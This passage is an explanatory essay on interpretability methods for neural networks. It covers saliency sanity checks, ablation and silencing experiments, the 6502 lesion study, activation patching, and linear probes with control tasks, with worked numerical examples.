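In 2021, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* challenged the test, arguing that its results depend on the pictures used. If a photograph contains one prominent object, maps from a trained network and a random one may both highlight it, because there is little else to highlight. Similar maps could then reflect the task rather than a fault in the saliency method.

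The paper therefore used images that contain two objects, such as a shape and a handwritten digit. One network was trained to identify the shape and another to identify the digit, while a third had random weights. A good map should highlight the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and should look different for the third. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed. In a version with photographs, their maps for a network trained to recognise an espresso covered only the half of the image containing it. The paper concludes that this kind of test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients over guided backpropagation.

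The result is compatible with the mathematics, which describes random networks. Guided backpropagation may reproduce whatever reaches a trained network's upper layers, and training can filter out the irrelevant object before it gets there. *A Theoretical Explanation* had left open how that filtering works. A guided backpropagation map can therefore contain information about the network, mixed with detail copied from the photograph. On an ordinary picture of a single dog, the user still cannot separate the two by eye. The reply therefore supports using the method on images with competing objects, but gives little support for its everyday use.

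The randomisation tests have become standard for new methods. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied them to networks that locate objects as well as name them. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) introduced a new method and tested it by randomising the weights of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, from the top layer down. The method's maps became much less like the originals as more layers were randomised.

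*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the same test on an image classifier called HiT, whose decisions it explains patch by patch. Randomising the weights produced maps that had a low rank correlation with the originals, though the Pearson correlation was higher. The paper takes the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but the test can't show that much. A program that coloured pixels at random, using the weights file as its source of random numbers, would also pass easily, because its map would change completely whenever the weights changed, even though it explained nothing about the classifier's decisions.

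Failing a test can therefore be strong evidence against a method, but passing removes only one reason for doubt. Better evidence comes from cases where the correct explanation is known, such as the review classifiers with ten features or the images with two objects. Nobody knows the correct map for a real photograph, so the best available check is to cover the region the method highlights and see whether the network's answer changes.

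## Removing parts of a network to see what fails

Covering part of a photograph shows whether a network's answer depends on that part. Ablation applies the same test inside the network. A researcher removes a unit, a channel or a whole layer and measures how much worse the network performs. The reasoning comes from the study of brain damage. According to *Methods matter*, a primer on such experiments in animals, brain activity that changes along with a behaviour shows only a correlation. To confirm that a brain region causes the behaviour, the experimenter has to interfere with the region and measure an effect on the behaviour.

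In 2016, Nautilus described computer scientists "removing pieces to see how others compensate". Researchers use "ablation" for two different experiments, and the remaining parts can learn to compensate only in the one where the network is trained after the removal.

In a silencing experiment, the researcher fixes a unit's activation at zero in a trained network and runs the test images without changing any other weights. This measures how much that particular network relies on the unit. In a retraining experiment, the researcher builds a new network without the part and trains it from scratch to see whether a network needs the part to learn the task at all. Silencing a part may lower accuracy even if a network trained without it performs well, because the remaining parts can learn to do the missing part's work during training.

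Researchers can also damage a trained network and then let it resume learning, an intermediate experiment that *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) calls recovery training.

### Networks trained with layers missing

In the best-known retraining experiment of the period, Zeiler and Fergus removed some of the layers from their copy of AlexNet and trained each reduced network from scratch.

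| Layers removed | Layers left | Error on training images (one guess) | Top-5 error on validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 35.1% | 18.1% |
| 7 | 7 | 27.4% | 18.4% |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 41.8% | 22.1% |
| 6 and 7 | 6 | 27.4% | 22.4% |
| 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 4 | 71.1% | 50.1% |

Layer 7 connects 4,096 units to the 4,096 units below, so it holds almost 17 million of AlexNet's 60 million weights. A network trained without it misclassified only about 150 more of the 50,000 validation images. When each network had one guess per image, the smaller one did slightly better, with an error rate of 40.0% against 40.5%.

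The 0.3-point difference shows only that a new network can be trained to perform about as well without layer 7. In the trained AlexNet, the output layer's weights were fitted to layer 7's activations, so if someone removed layer 7 and fed layer 6's activations straight to the output layer without retraining, accuracy would almost certainly collapse.

Removing layers 3 and 4 raised the top-5 error by 4.0 points, and removing layers 6 and 7 raised it by 4.3. If the two effects were independent, removing all four layers would raise the error by about 8 points, but it rose by 32. Either pair of layers can apparently make up for most of the loss of the other, which neither experiment could have shown alone. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that a minimum depth matters more to the network than any individual section.

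The four-layer network also got 71.1% of its own training images wrong, so it had failed to learn the task. A four-layer network with layer sizes and training settings chosen for it might do better. The 50.1% result therefore applies to this one stripped-down design, not to shallow networks in general.

### Silencing the selective units

Retraining a large network for every unit would take far too long, but silencing a unit is quick enough to repeat for thousands of them. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) used silencing to test whether the units with the clearest preferences are the important ones, as much of the work on preferred stimuli had assumed.

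The team, at the AI company DeepMind, studied three networks: a small one that reads handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories), and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. They computed each unit's class selectivity, the comparison of averages described earlier, then silenced the unit and measured how much the network's error on test images rose.

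In the digit network, selectivity and damage were almost uncorrelated (rank correlation 0.095). In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, selective channels were no more important than the others. The results were similar when Morcos and colleagues replaced selectivity with mutual information, which can also be high for units that carry information about several classes at once.

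They suggested that highly selective units might harm a network, and that studying such units, or synthesising their preferred images, could mislead researchers. But they had measured selectivity only for classes. A unit that responds only to vertical edges, in photographs of every class, would get a low score. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, cite a 2018 study by Ukita in which silencing units that strongly preferred edges at one angle did more damage than silencing units with a weaker preference.

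The choice of replacement value matters too. Morcos and colleagues compared setting a channel to zero with setting it to its average over the training images, and found that using the average did more damage. One possible reason is that many units are inactive for most images. If a unit outputs 10 for one photograph in ten and 0 for the rest, its average is 1. Setting it to 1 changes its output for every photograph, while setting it to 0 changes its output for only one in ten.

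Morcos and colleagues also silenced many units together to compare networks trained on true labels with networks trained on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. As they silenced more randomly chosen units, the memorising networks lost accuracy sooner. They reasoned that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so silencing units at random is more likely to affect units the network is using.

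Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same layout, all trained on correct labels, the five that did best on new images also withstood silencing better than the five that did worst. In another experiment, across networks trained with 96 different combinations of settings, robustness to silencing had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. An engineer could therefore use silencing to choose good settings without setting aside test images. Morcos and colleagues cautioned that they had shown this only on simple datasets.

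### One unit and 365 kinds of place

Within months, Bolei Zhou, who had led the earlier study of object detectors in scene networks, replied with *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018). Zhou's team silenced units in the same way but also measured accuracy for each class. One channel in the fifth convolutional layer of a scene network responded to beds. Silencing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

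A selective unit can matter little to a network's overall accuracy but a great deal to its accuracy on one class. Suppose a network sorts photographs into 100 classes and is tested on 100 photographs of each. Unit A responds to beds, and silencing it makes the network misclassify 30 more bedroom photographs but no more of any other class. Unit B responds weakly to many things, and silencing it makes the network misclassify one more photograph in every class.

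| | Unit A (selective) | Unit B (unselective) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra photographs missed, out of 10,000 | 30 | 100 |
| Fall in overall accuracy | 0.3 points | 1 point |
| Fall in the worst-hit class | 30 points | 1 point |

B is more than three times as important as A when importance is measured by the drop in overall accuracy, but A is 30 times as important as B when it is measured by the drop in accuracy on the worst-hit class.

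The same arithmetic applies to the real bed channel. Zhou and colleagues had 200 test photographs for each of 365 kinds of place, or 73,000 in total, so a 0.2-point fall in accuracy is a net loss of about 146 correctly classified photographs. Youth hostels account for 46 of these and bedrooms for 30, which together make up roughly half of the net loss. The share is approximate because the published accuracies are rounded.

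Averaging explains less of the CIFAR-10 result because, with only ten classes, a 30-point fall in accuracy on one class would lower overall accuracy by 3 points, which is hard to miss. Most of the negative correlation arose in the early layers, possibly because a channel that detects edges or colours is useful for every class and therefore scores low on class selectivity.

Like the bed channel, more than half the channels in its layer cut accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when silenced. Silencing a channel that responded to waterfalls cut accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. Zhou and colleagues also confirmed Morcos and colleagues' finding that silencing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, but they found that it reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more.

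Silencing almost any part of a layer could cause a large drop in accuracy for at least one of the 365 classes, so Zhou and colleagues needed a control. They silenced random mixtures of a layer's channels, one mixture at a time, and the worst-hit class lost less accuracy than when they silenced real channels. They also trained a simple classifier on three networks to predict which class would lose the most accuracy without a given channel, based on how well that channel matched various labelled concepts. On two other networks, it was right for 39% of channels, far better than chance with 365 classes.

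Each class depends on several channels. When the team removed the channels that mattered most to a class one after another, accuracy fell by an average of 28 points after five removals and by more than 40 after ten. Removing the same number of random channels made almost no difference.

Training affects how concentrated this work is. Dropout, a common training technique, silences randomly chosen units at every step so that the network can't depend on any of them. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to half the channels of the fifth layer, silencing any single channel did much less damage, and far fewer channels matched a nameable concept. The network was also 2% less accurate. Morcos and colleagues found that a network that memorises its training images can withstand dropout by keeping just enough copies of each piece of information, but its accuracy drops quickly once a researcher silences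 more units than dropout did.

### Whether a network needs selective units

Silencing units can't settle whether selective units are good for a network. If silencing a bed channel lowers a trained network's accuracy on bedrooms, another network might still have learned to recognize bedrooms equally well without such a channel. If accuracy doesn't drop, other channels may be carrying the same information. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), one group confirmed the single-unit findings of Morcos and colleagues, but when it silenced many units together, its results suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial.

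Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained new networks, adding a term to the objective function that made units more or less selective. They found that networks do not need to learn class selectivity, and that learning it sometimes makes them perform worse. This is stronger evidence than the 2018 correlations because the experiment changed selectivity itself. The result is compatible with the bed channel, since a network may rely on a selective unit that it could have done without, just as AlexNet relies on its seventh layer.

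*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) tracked selectivity throughout training and found that it is important for learning in the early epochs, the first few passes through the training images. A lesion study of the finished network would not reveal this.

### Cells with no wire to the output

A lesion can also show that a part matters when the wiring gives no reason to expect it, as in Adrian Thompson's evolved tone detector from the first section. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996) describes how Thompson used artificial evolution to configure a 10 by 10 corner of a reprogrammable chip. Each of the 100 cells could take signals from its four neighbours and perform a simple logical operation on them. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock, although each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds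 and one cycle of the faster tone lasts 100,000 nanoseconds. After about 4,100 generations, it made no visible errors.

Thompson first traced every path that led to the output and found that only about half of the cells and wires were on any of them. He then looked for the largest set of cells that he could disable together without affecting performance. A program picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and tested the circuit. If performance stayed the same, the program left the cell fixed and went on to another.

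The search left 32 cells that the circuit needed, including some with no connected path to the output. Disabling one of these unconnected cells severely degraded the circuit. The lesions showed that the cells mattered but not how they affected the output, and Thompson could only suggest mechanisms, perhaps the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring cells.

In Thompson's own tests, the circuit was less fragile than Nautilus reported. When he moved it to a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. It worked throughout the 10-degree range in which it had evolved, and outside that range the output flickered a small fraction of the time.

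The search also wrongly disabled some cells in the top left corner. Disabling any one of them had too small an effect for the program to detect, but the combined effect was obvious. Thompson had to correct the search by hand, watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. A researcher doing a lesion study of a neural network can make the same mistake by silencing units one at a time and discarding each one that seems harmless.

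### The Donkey Kong transistor

Thompson's circuit had no designer who could say what each cell was for. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, the neuroscientists Jonas and Kording (2017) tested their field's methods on a chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, used in the Apple I and an early Atari games console, and treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as behaviours, as if the chip were an animal. For the lesion study, they forced each of the 3,510 transistors permanently on and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

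| Effect of the lesion | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

In the study of brain damage, the classic evidence for a specialised region is a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs function A but not B and a different lesion impairs B but not A. A transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong and another whose removal stops only Space Invaders would meet this definition. Jonas and Kording call findings such as a "Donkey Kong transistor" "grossly misleading", because the transistors are parts of simple circuits such as adders, which sum two numbers. A game fails if starting it happens to require the damaged circuit, so the result is weak evidence of what the transistor does and probably won't carry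 over to a fourth game.

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) presents a precursor of the idea as a thought experiment. A neuropsychologist gathers a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that those with a faulty picture all have damage to the video card. She correctly concludes that the picture depends on the card, but she still can't say how the computer works.

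Jonas and Kording thought that experimenters would learn more from lesions if they could isolate one operation, for instance by making the chip do the same addition at every step. A lesion that made the sum wrong would then indicate damage to the adder.

Neuroscientists were divided over the results, which the pair released in 2016. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute told Science News (*What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*) that the comparison was "provocative, but misleading". He argued that brains contain many circuits that can take over when others fail, and that they have no division between software and hardware. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory was more sympathetic. He said the lesion experiment got at the core problem of his field, that researchers can assign functions to brain areas without knowing how the brain computes. Christof Koch of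 the Allen Institute for Brain Science welcomed the study's message of humility.

Artificial networks fall between the chip and the brain. They are as repeatable as the chip, but like brains they contain a good deal of redundancy, and their weights are both the program and the machinery. An image classifier also runs the same computation for every photograph, whereas the chip executes different instructions for each game. The bed channel's role is better supported than the Donkey Kong transistor's, because the images that activated the channel most strongly suggested in advance which classes would be harder to recognize without it. But such evidence can also mislead. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although none of the five they displayed was directly related to it.

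*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* responded to Jonas and Kording by testing lesions on a network instead of a chip. It cites diaschisis, in which damage to one part of the brain affects distant regions, even ones not directly connected to it. Because the parts affect one another, removing each one in turn may still give a poor picture of what it contributes. The obvious remedy is to remove parts in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the group. The chip has about 6.2 million pairs of transistors, and far more groups of three.

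### Giving a unit its activation from another input

Silencing a unit may put the rest of the network into a state that no real input would produce. Many researchers therefore give the unit the activation it had for a different input, a method usually called activation patching. The researcher chooses two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a photograph of a bedroom and the same photograph with the bed edited out. The researcher runs the network on the edited photograph and stores every activation, then runs it on the original with one unit's activation overwritten by the stored value. If the network's answer changes, the difference in that unit's activation was enough to change it.

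Suppose a unit outputs 5 for most photographs and 7 for those showing a bed, and the network computes its "bedroom" score as three times that output minus 15.

| Unit's activation | Score for "bedroom" |
|---|---|
| 7 (original photograph) | 6 |
| 5 (taken from the photograph without the bed) | 0 |
| 0 (silenced) | −15 |

Replacing the unit's value with its value from the edited photograph lowers the score by 6, which is the effect of the bed. Silencing the unit lowers the score by 21, because it also removes the constant 5 that the network adapted to during training. A researcher who only silenced the unit would greatly overestimate how much beds affect the score.

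The method also works on groups of units and on features learned by a second network. In a 2025 study, Anthropic swapped features representing Texas in its own language model for ones representing California, and the model's answer about a state capital changed from Austin to Sacramento.

Even with frozen weights, other units can compensate for a removed unit and hide its role. Suppose unit P outputs 4 when there is a bed. Unit Q, in the next layer, also receives evidence of the bed from elsewhere, but P suppresses Q, so Q outputs max(0, 4 − P). The score is P + Q. Removing P raises Q from 0 to 4, so the score stays at 4.

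| Intervention | P | Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Silence P | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Silence Q | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Silence P and hold Q at its original value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Silencing P seems to have no effect, although P supplied the whole score in the intact network, because Q takes over at once, without any learning. Researchers who study language models call this self-repair. To measure P's own contribution, they have to stop Q from reacting.

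Patching can also produce an effect that never occurs in normal use. Suppose units R and S both output 3 when there is a bed and 0 when there isn't, and a later unit T outputs max(0, R − S). On real photographs R and S are always equal, so T is always 0. If a researcher sets R to 3 in a photograph without a bed and leaves S alone, T jumps to 3 and may change the answer. The experiment wrongly suggests that R normally transmits information about beds through T. Patching R and S together would leave T at 0 and reveal the error. When the researcher doesn't know which units belong together, comparing later layers' activations with those that real inputs produce helps.

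## Reading what a whole layer encodes

A method that examines one unit at a time can miss most of what a layer contains. In Network Dissection's rotation test, most concepts lost their detectors only because the information had moved from single channels into combinations of channels. Other methods therefore analyze all of a layer's activations together. The most common is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from those activations.

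### A classifier on every layer

The researcher freezes the network, runs labelled examples through it and stores the activations of the chosen layer. The probe then computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the list of the layer's activations, W holds one set of weights per category, b adds a constant for each category, and p gives the probe's confidence in each. Training adjusts only W and b. The researcher measures the probe's accuracy on examples left out of its training, then does the same for the other layers to see where the property becomes easy to read. Rotating a layer's channels makes no difference to the best possible probe, because W can include the reverse rotation.

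The network's outputs don't pass through the probe, so its accuracy stays exactly the same.

Zeiler and Fergus ran an early version of the experiment in 2013, mainly to see whether features learned from ImageNet would be useful for other collections. They kept the lower layers of their revised network and trained a linear classifier on top, using 30 photographs per category from the Caltech-101 collection and 60 per category from the larger Caltech-256. Some of the Caltech photographs were also in ImageNet, so they first removed these from the ImageNet training set and retrained the network.

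| Highest layer kept | Accuracy on Caltech-101 | Accuracy on Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 24.6% |
| 2 | 66.2% | 39.6% |
| 3 | 72.3% | 46.0% |
| 4 | 76.6% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 86.2% | 65.6% |
| 7 | 85.5% | 71.7% |

For comparison, a whole network trained from scratch on the same Caltech-101 photographs reached only 46.5%. The categories clearly became easier to separate at each higher layer, at least up to layer 5. Even in this early case, whether the next two layers helped on Caltech-101 depended on the classifier used as the probe. With the support vector machine in the table, accuracy fell by 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error. With a softmax classifier, it rose from 82.9% to 85.4%.

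### Easier to read, but not more informative

In October 2016, Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* turned the idea into a general tool. They began with the fact that each layer is a function of the layer below, which seems to make the tool pointless because information about the correct label can only stay the same or decrease from the pixels upward.

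A tiny network shows how a probe's accuracy can rise anyway. Its input is an image of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each dark (0) or bright (1), and its task is to decide whether they differ. The hidden layer has two units, which output max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁).

| Pixels | Do they differ? | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | no | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | yes | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | yes | 0, 1 |

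A linear classifier can get at most three of the four cases right from the pixels, but it can get all four right from the activations by adding them up and answering "yes" if the sum exceeds 0.5. Yet the layer has lost information, since two dark pixels now produce the same activations as two bright ones. A probe measures how much of the information a linear classifier can use immediately. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the same file as computer code. The code contains everything in the picture, but a person couldn't quickly recognise the lion from it.

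They also probed untrained networks. In a 32-layer network with random weights, the probes' error on a very easy artificial task rose from almost zero at the input towards 50%, the rate for guessing, in the deepest layers. This may be one reason why very deep networks are hard to train, because the final classifier starts out with useless activations and sends back useless gradients. But in a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, the random layers lowered the probes' error from 8% to 2% before any training. High probe accuracy is therefore evidence that a network has learned something only if the same probe does worse on an untrained copy.

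Their best example of diagnosis is a 128-layer network, deliberately made far too deep for the digit task. To make it trainable, they added a connection that also carried the input directly to layer 64. They expected training to use the upper half first and bring in the lower half later. The probes showed that layers 1 to 63 remained useless even after long training. The network's error rate would not have revealed this, since it was learning the task with the other half.

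Alain and Bengio wanted to do the same for Inception, the large image network, and saved a copy of it every hour for two to three weeks of training. Training about 20 probes for each copy would have required some 7,000 to 10,000 probes, which they called "absolutely impossible". The size of the probes was a large part of the problem. One point in the network has 426,320 activations, so a full probe for ImageNet's 1,000 categories would need 426 million weights, seven times as many as AlexNet. In a later version of the paper, they gave each probe only 1,000 randomly chosen activations and found that the error fell at almost every successive layer. They left open why it fell so smoothly when the training objective applies directly only to the last layer.

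### Reconstructing the photograph

A probe can find only a property for which the researcher has labels. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, tried to recover the whole photograph from a layer's activations, so that anything missing from the reconstruction would point to what the layer had discarded. They looked for

x* = argmin (‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λR(x))

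Φ₀ lists the activations for the original photograph, Φ(x) lists those for a candidate image x, and R(x) is a natural image prior that penalises extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The search starts from noise and follows the gradient, as in activation maximisation, but it aims to match a whole layer's activations rather than excite one unit. Separate searches can end at different images. In the two-pixel network, a search for the activations (0, 0) might return two dark pixels or two bright ones, which shows that the layer encodes whether the pixels match but not how bright they are.

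Mahendran and Vedaldi applied this method to every layer of a close copy of AlexNet. The first few layers gave back almost the original photograph, and the later convolutional layers gave a fuzzier but still faithful one. The fully connected layers produced arrangements of similar parts. A photograph of a flamingo, for instance, came back as several flamingos or pieces of flamingo at different positions and sizes. They also reconstructed images from each of the two groups of channels that AlexNet's designers had placed on separate graphics processors. One group carried coarse colour and the other fine detail in brightness, although nobody had designed them to differ in this way.

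Mahendran and Vedaldi's error figures compare activations, not pixels. Reconstructions from the last layer had an average error of 8.5%, lower than for most other layers, which means that the search easily found an image that the network treats almost like the original. With a prior 100 times weaker, the error fell to 5.3%, but they report that weakening the prior considerably gives images that barely resemble a photograph.

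Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a decoder, a network that takes a layer's activations and predicts the pixels. Training penalises the squared error of each pixel, so the decoder's best prediction is the average of all the photographs that would give those activations, and details that the activations don't determine come out blurred. Its images from the top layers were blurry, but they had the right colours and the large objects in roughly the right places, even when the decoder received only the 1,000 final scores. Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the same layers had lost both the colours and the positions.

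This is probably because the two methods minimise different errors. If changing a flamingo's colour or position barely alters the top layer's activations, a search that only has to match activations can get either wrong with little increase in its error. A decoder trained on many photographs can learn to use the small differences that remain in the activations to recover both.

But a decoder can also add details that were never in the activations. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained another decoder on an older, hand-designed description of edges, computed from grey versions of the photographs. It often coloured grass, sky and sea correctly, only because it had learned their usual colours. To illustrate how AlexNet's last layer preserves colour, they recoloured a red apple green and blue. This is a better test than a green lawn because a decoder couldn't guess from typical colours that an apple is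 blue.

### When the probe learns the task itself

Probes have the same weakness. A powerful enough classifier, given enough training examples, can learn a task from almost any activations that still identify the input. A high score may therefore be due mostly to what the probe has learned rather than to how the network organises its information.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) found a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from that list, choosing among 45 tags such as "singular noun" and "adjective".

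For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a tag drawn at random and kept it fixed. "Dog" might always count as a verb and "ran" always as a number, whatever the sentence. No rule of grammar connects these tags, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. (This has nothing to do with the selectivity of a unit for a class.)

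| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task, but it could also memorise nonsense almost perfectly, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowered its accuracy on the real task and made memorising much harder. Dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, did not reliably help. In company names like "Environmental Systems Co.", the large probe often mislabelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, a label the linear probe mostly avoided. It had probably combined two separate clues, a final "s" and a capital letter.

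Control tasks can also change how layers compare. For this comparison, Hewitt and Liang used only linear probes, and they made the untrained layers by placing random layers on top of ELMo's basic word representations.

| Activations from | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo's first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo's second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

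Judged by probe accuracy alone, ELMo's second layer looks worse than its first and hardly better than random layers. But words are harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe that reaches 96.6% accuracy there must rely on something else, presumably grammar. Hewitt and Liang leave open which layer represents parts of speech better. They object to an earlier comparison of probes to thermometers and instead compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on both their skill and their materials.

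*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticises this method. It tested a probe that prompts a language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. I think this limited objection is right, because the activations have to identify the word before any probe can memorise its tag.

 

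Other proposals drop the control task and account for the probe's complexity directly. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that researchers should judge a probe's accuracy and complexity together, because either one alone can be gamed. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how short a message could convey all the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that memorises thousands of words needs a long message, so memorising worsens its score. The paper reports that this measure needs less tuning than selectivity does.

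### Present but not used

Even when a selective probe finds a property in a layer, the network may not use it. If one unit in the layer tracks the tense of a sentence and every unit above gives that unit a weight of zero, a probe will read the tense perfectly, although the unit never affects the network's answer.

To see how often something like this happens, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks of the same design to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. They trained one network on 69,652 pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help it choose the answer. They trained another on the same number of ordinary pairs. They then tested how well a probe on each network could tell past tense from present, a task on which guessing scores 50%.

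| Starting word descriptions | Tense useless in training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Learned beforehand from other text | 82.8% | 82.9% |
| Random | 63.1% | 63.8% |

The probe scored just as well when tense could not have helped the network, so the first row is not good evidence that the network relies on tense, although it would usually be treated as such. Most of the information about tense came from the word descriptions that both networks started with. Even without those, the probe did clearly better than chance.

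In real sentences, tense might have been tied to something useful, so Ravichander and colleagues also invented a task with strings of letters. The task was to determine whether two strings began with the same letter. The experimenters inserted a "c" further along in half of the strings, chosen at random. The "c" had no connection with the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units kept less of this useless information, perhaps because they had no spare capacity. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that failing to find a property can be more informative than finding it.

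### Joining probes to interventions

Showing that a network uses a property requires changing the property inside the network, for the same reason that ablation is needed to test a unit. A linear probe suggests how to do it. Its weights w define a direction, and the researcher can subtract the part of the activations that lies along it:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) applies this plan to the language model BERT. It removes a property such as part of speech from the activations, passes what is left to the layer that predicts words, and measures how the predictions change. The properties that probes read most accurately were not necessarily the ones whose removal affected the predictions, so high probe accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model used a property.

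Removing the direction a probe uses can leave the same information elsewhere in the layer. Suppose two units both output 1 for the past tense and 0 for the present, and a probe relies only on the first, so w = (1, 0). The formula turns (1, 1) into (0, 1). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read the tense from the second unit, and so can the rest of the network. If the network's behaviour stays the same, the researcher might wrongly conclude that it doesn't use tense. The full title of *Refit the Probe* (2026) calls single-direction ablation "not a necessity test", and its main title suggests the precaution of training a new probe after the removal.

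Ravichander and colleagues point out that even if a network does worse after a property is removed, the property was not necessarily important. For example, the removal may have taken other information with it. Their own attempts to suppress a property by further training did not fully succeed.

### Probes on language models in 2026

Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, presents them as the way to check a probe's accuracy and treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode a property. Given the experiment with the letter "c", high selectivity is evidence only that the property is present in the activations.

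Probes work best where the property is simple and exactly defined. *Refit the Probe* trained small networks to track properties such as whether a sequence has contained an odd or even number of ones, or how brackets are nested. The real probes scored between 99.97% and 100% on these two tasks. On the odd-or-even task, control probes stayed within 0.2 points of the 50% expected from guessing. On the hardest task, which involves reordering three items, the probe score for one type of network fell to 93.8%, against a baseline of about 18%.

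Results are less tidy in larger models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studied LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, language models with roughly eight and seven billion parameters. It patched activations from the models' step-by-step reasoning and trained probes to predict which patches would recover the answer. This links the two methods closely, because the probes' labels are the results of the patching.

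Patches from early in the reasoning succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting where a patch came from. One of the study's controls therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, so that a control probe could learn only that early positions do better. The study scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen. They had picked up something beyond position, but without the near-certainty seen in the small networks.

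Each of those probes covered a single task and a single layer, so the figures don't measure how well a probe would do on a different task. A probe that had learned only position ("early is good") would pass an ordinary test on held-out examples of the same task, then fail on a task where the late steps matter. Similarly, if all the lies in a lie-detection probe's training data came from role-play, the probe could learn to recognise role-play instead of lying. Exposing that fault would take examples of honest role-play and of lies told outside role-play, not just more held-out examples of the same kind.

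## Single units, directions and learned features

Most of the tools described so far examine one unit at a time, much as an electrode records from one cell. A probe reads a direction, which is a weighted combination of all the units in a layer. If a network stores information in directions, a researcher could inspect every unit in a layer and still miss most of what the layer represents. Experiments from 2013 onwards suggested that networks might store information this way.

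### Random directions that look meaningful

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made one change to the usual recording experiment. To find what unit i responds to, a researcher picks the images with the highest value of

φ(x)·eᵢ

Here φ(x) is the list of the layer's activations for image x, and eᵢ is a list with 1 in place i and 0 everywhere else, so the product is unit i's activation. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a list of random weights, v, so each image's score became the sum of all the units' activations weighted by v.

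Szegedy and colleagues compared single units with random directions in AlexNet and in a convolutional network that recognized handwritten digits, using images from outside the training sets. In the digit network, the images that most strongly activated one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those that scored highest along one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The photographs that scored highest along random directions in AlexNet also seemed to have something in common. The researchers concluded that single units are no better than random directions for studying what a layer represents.

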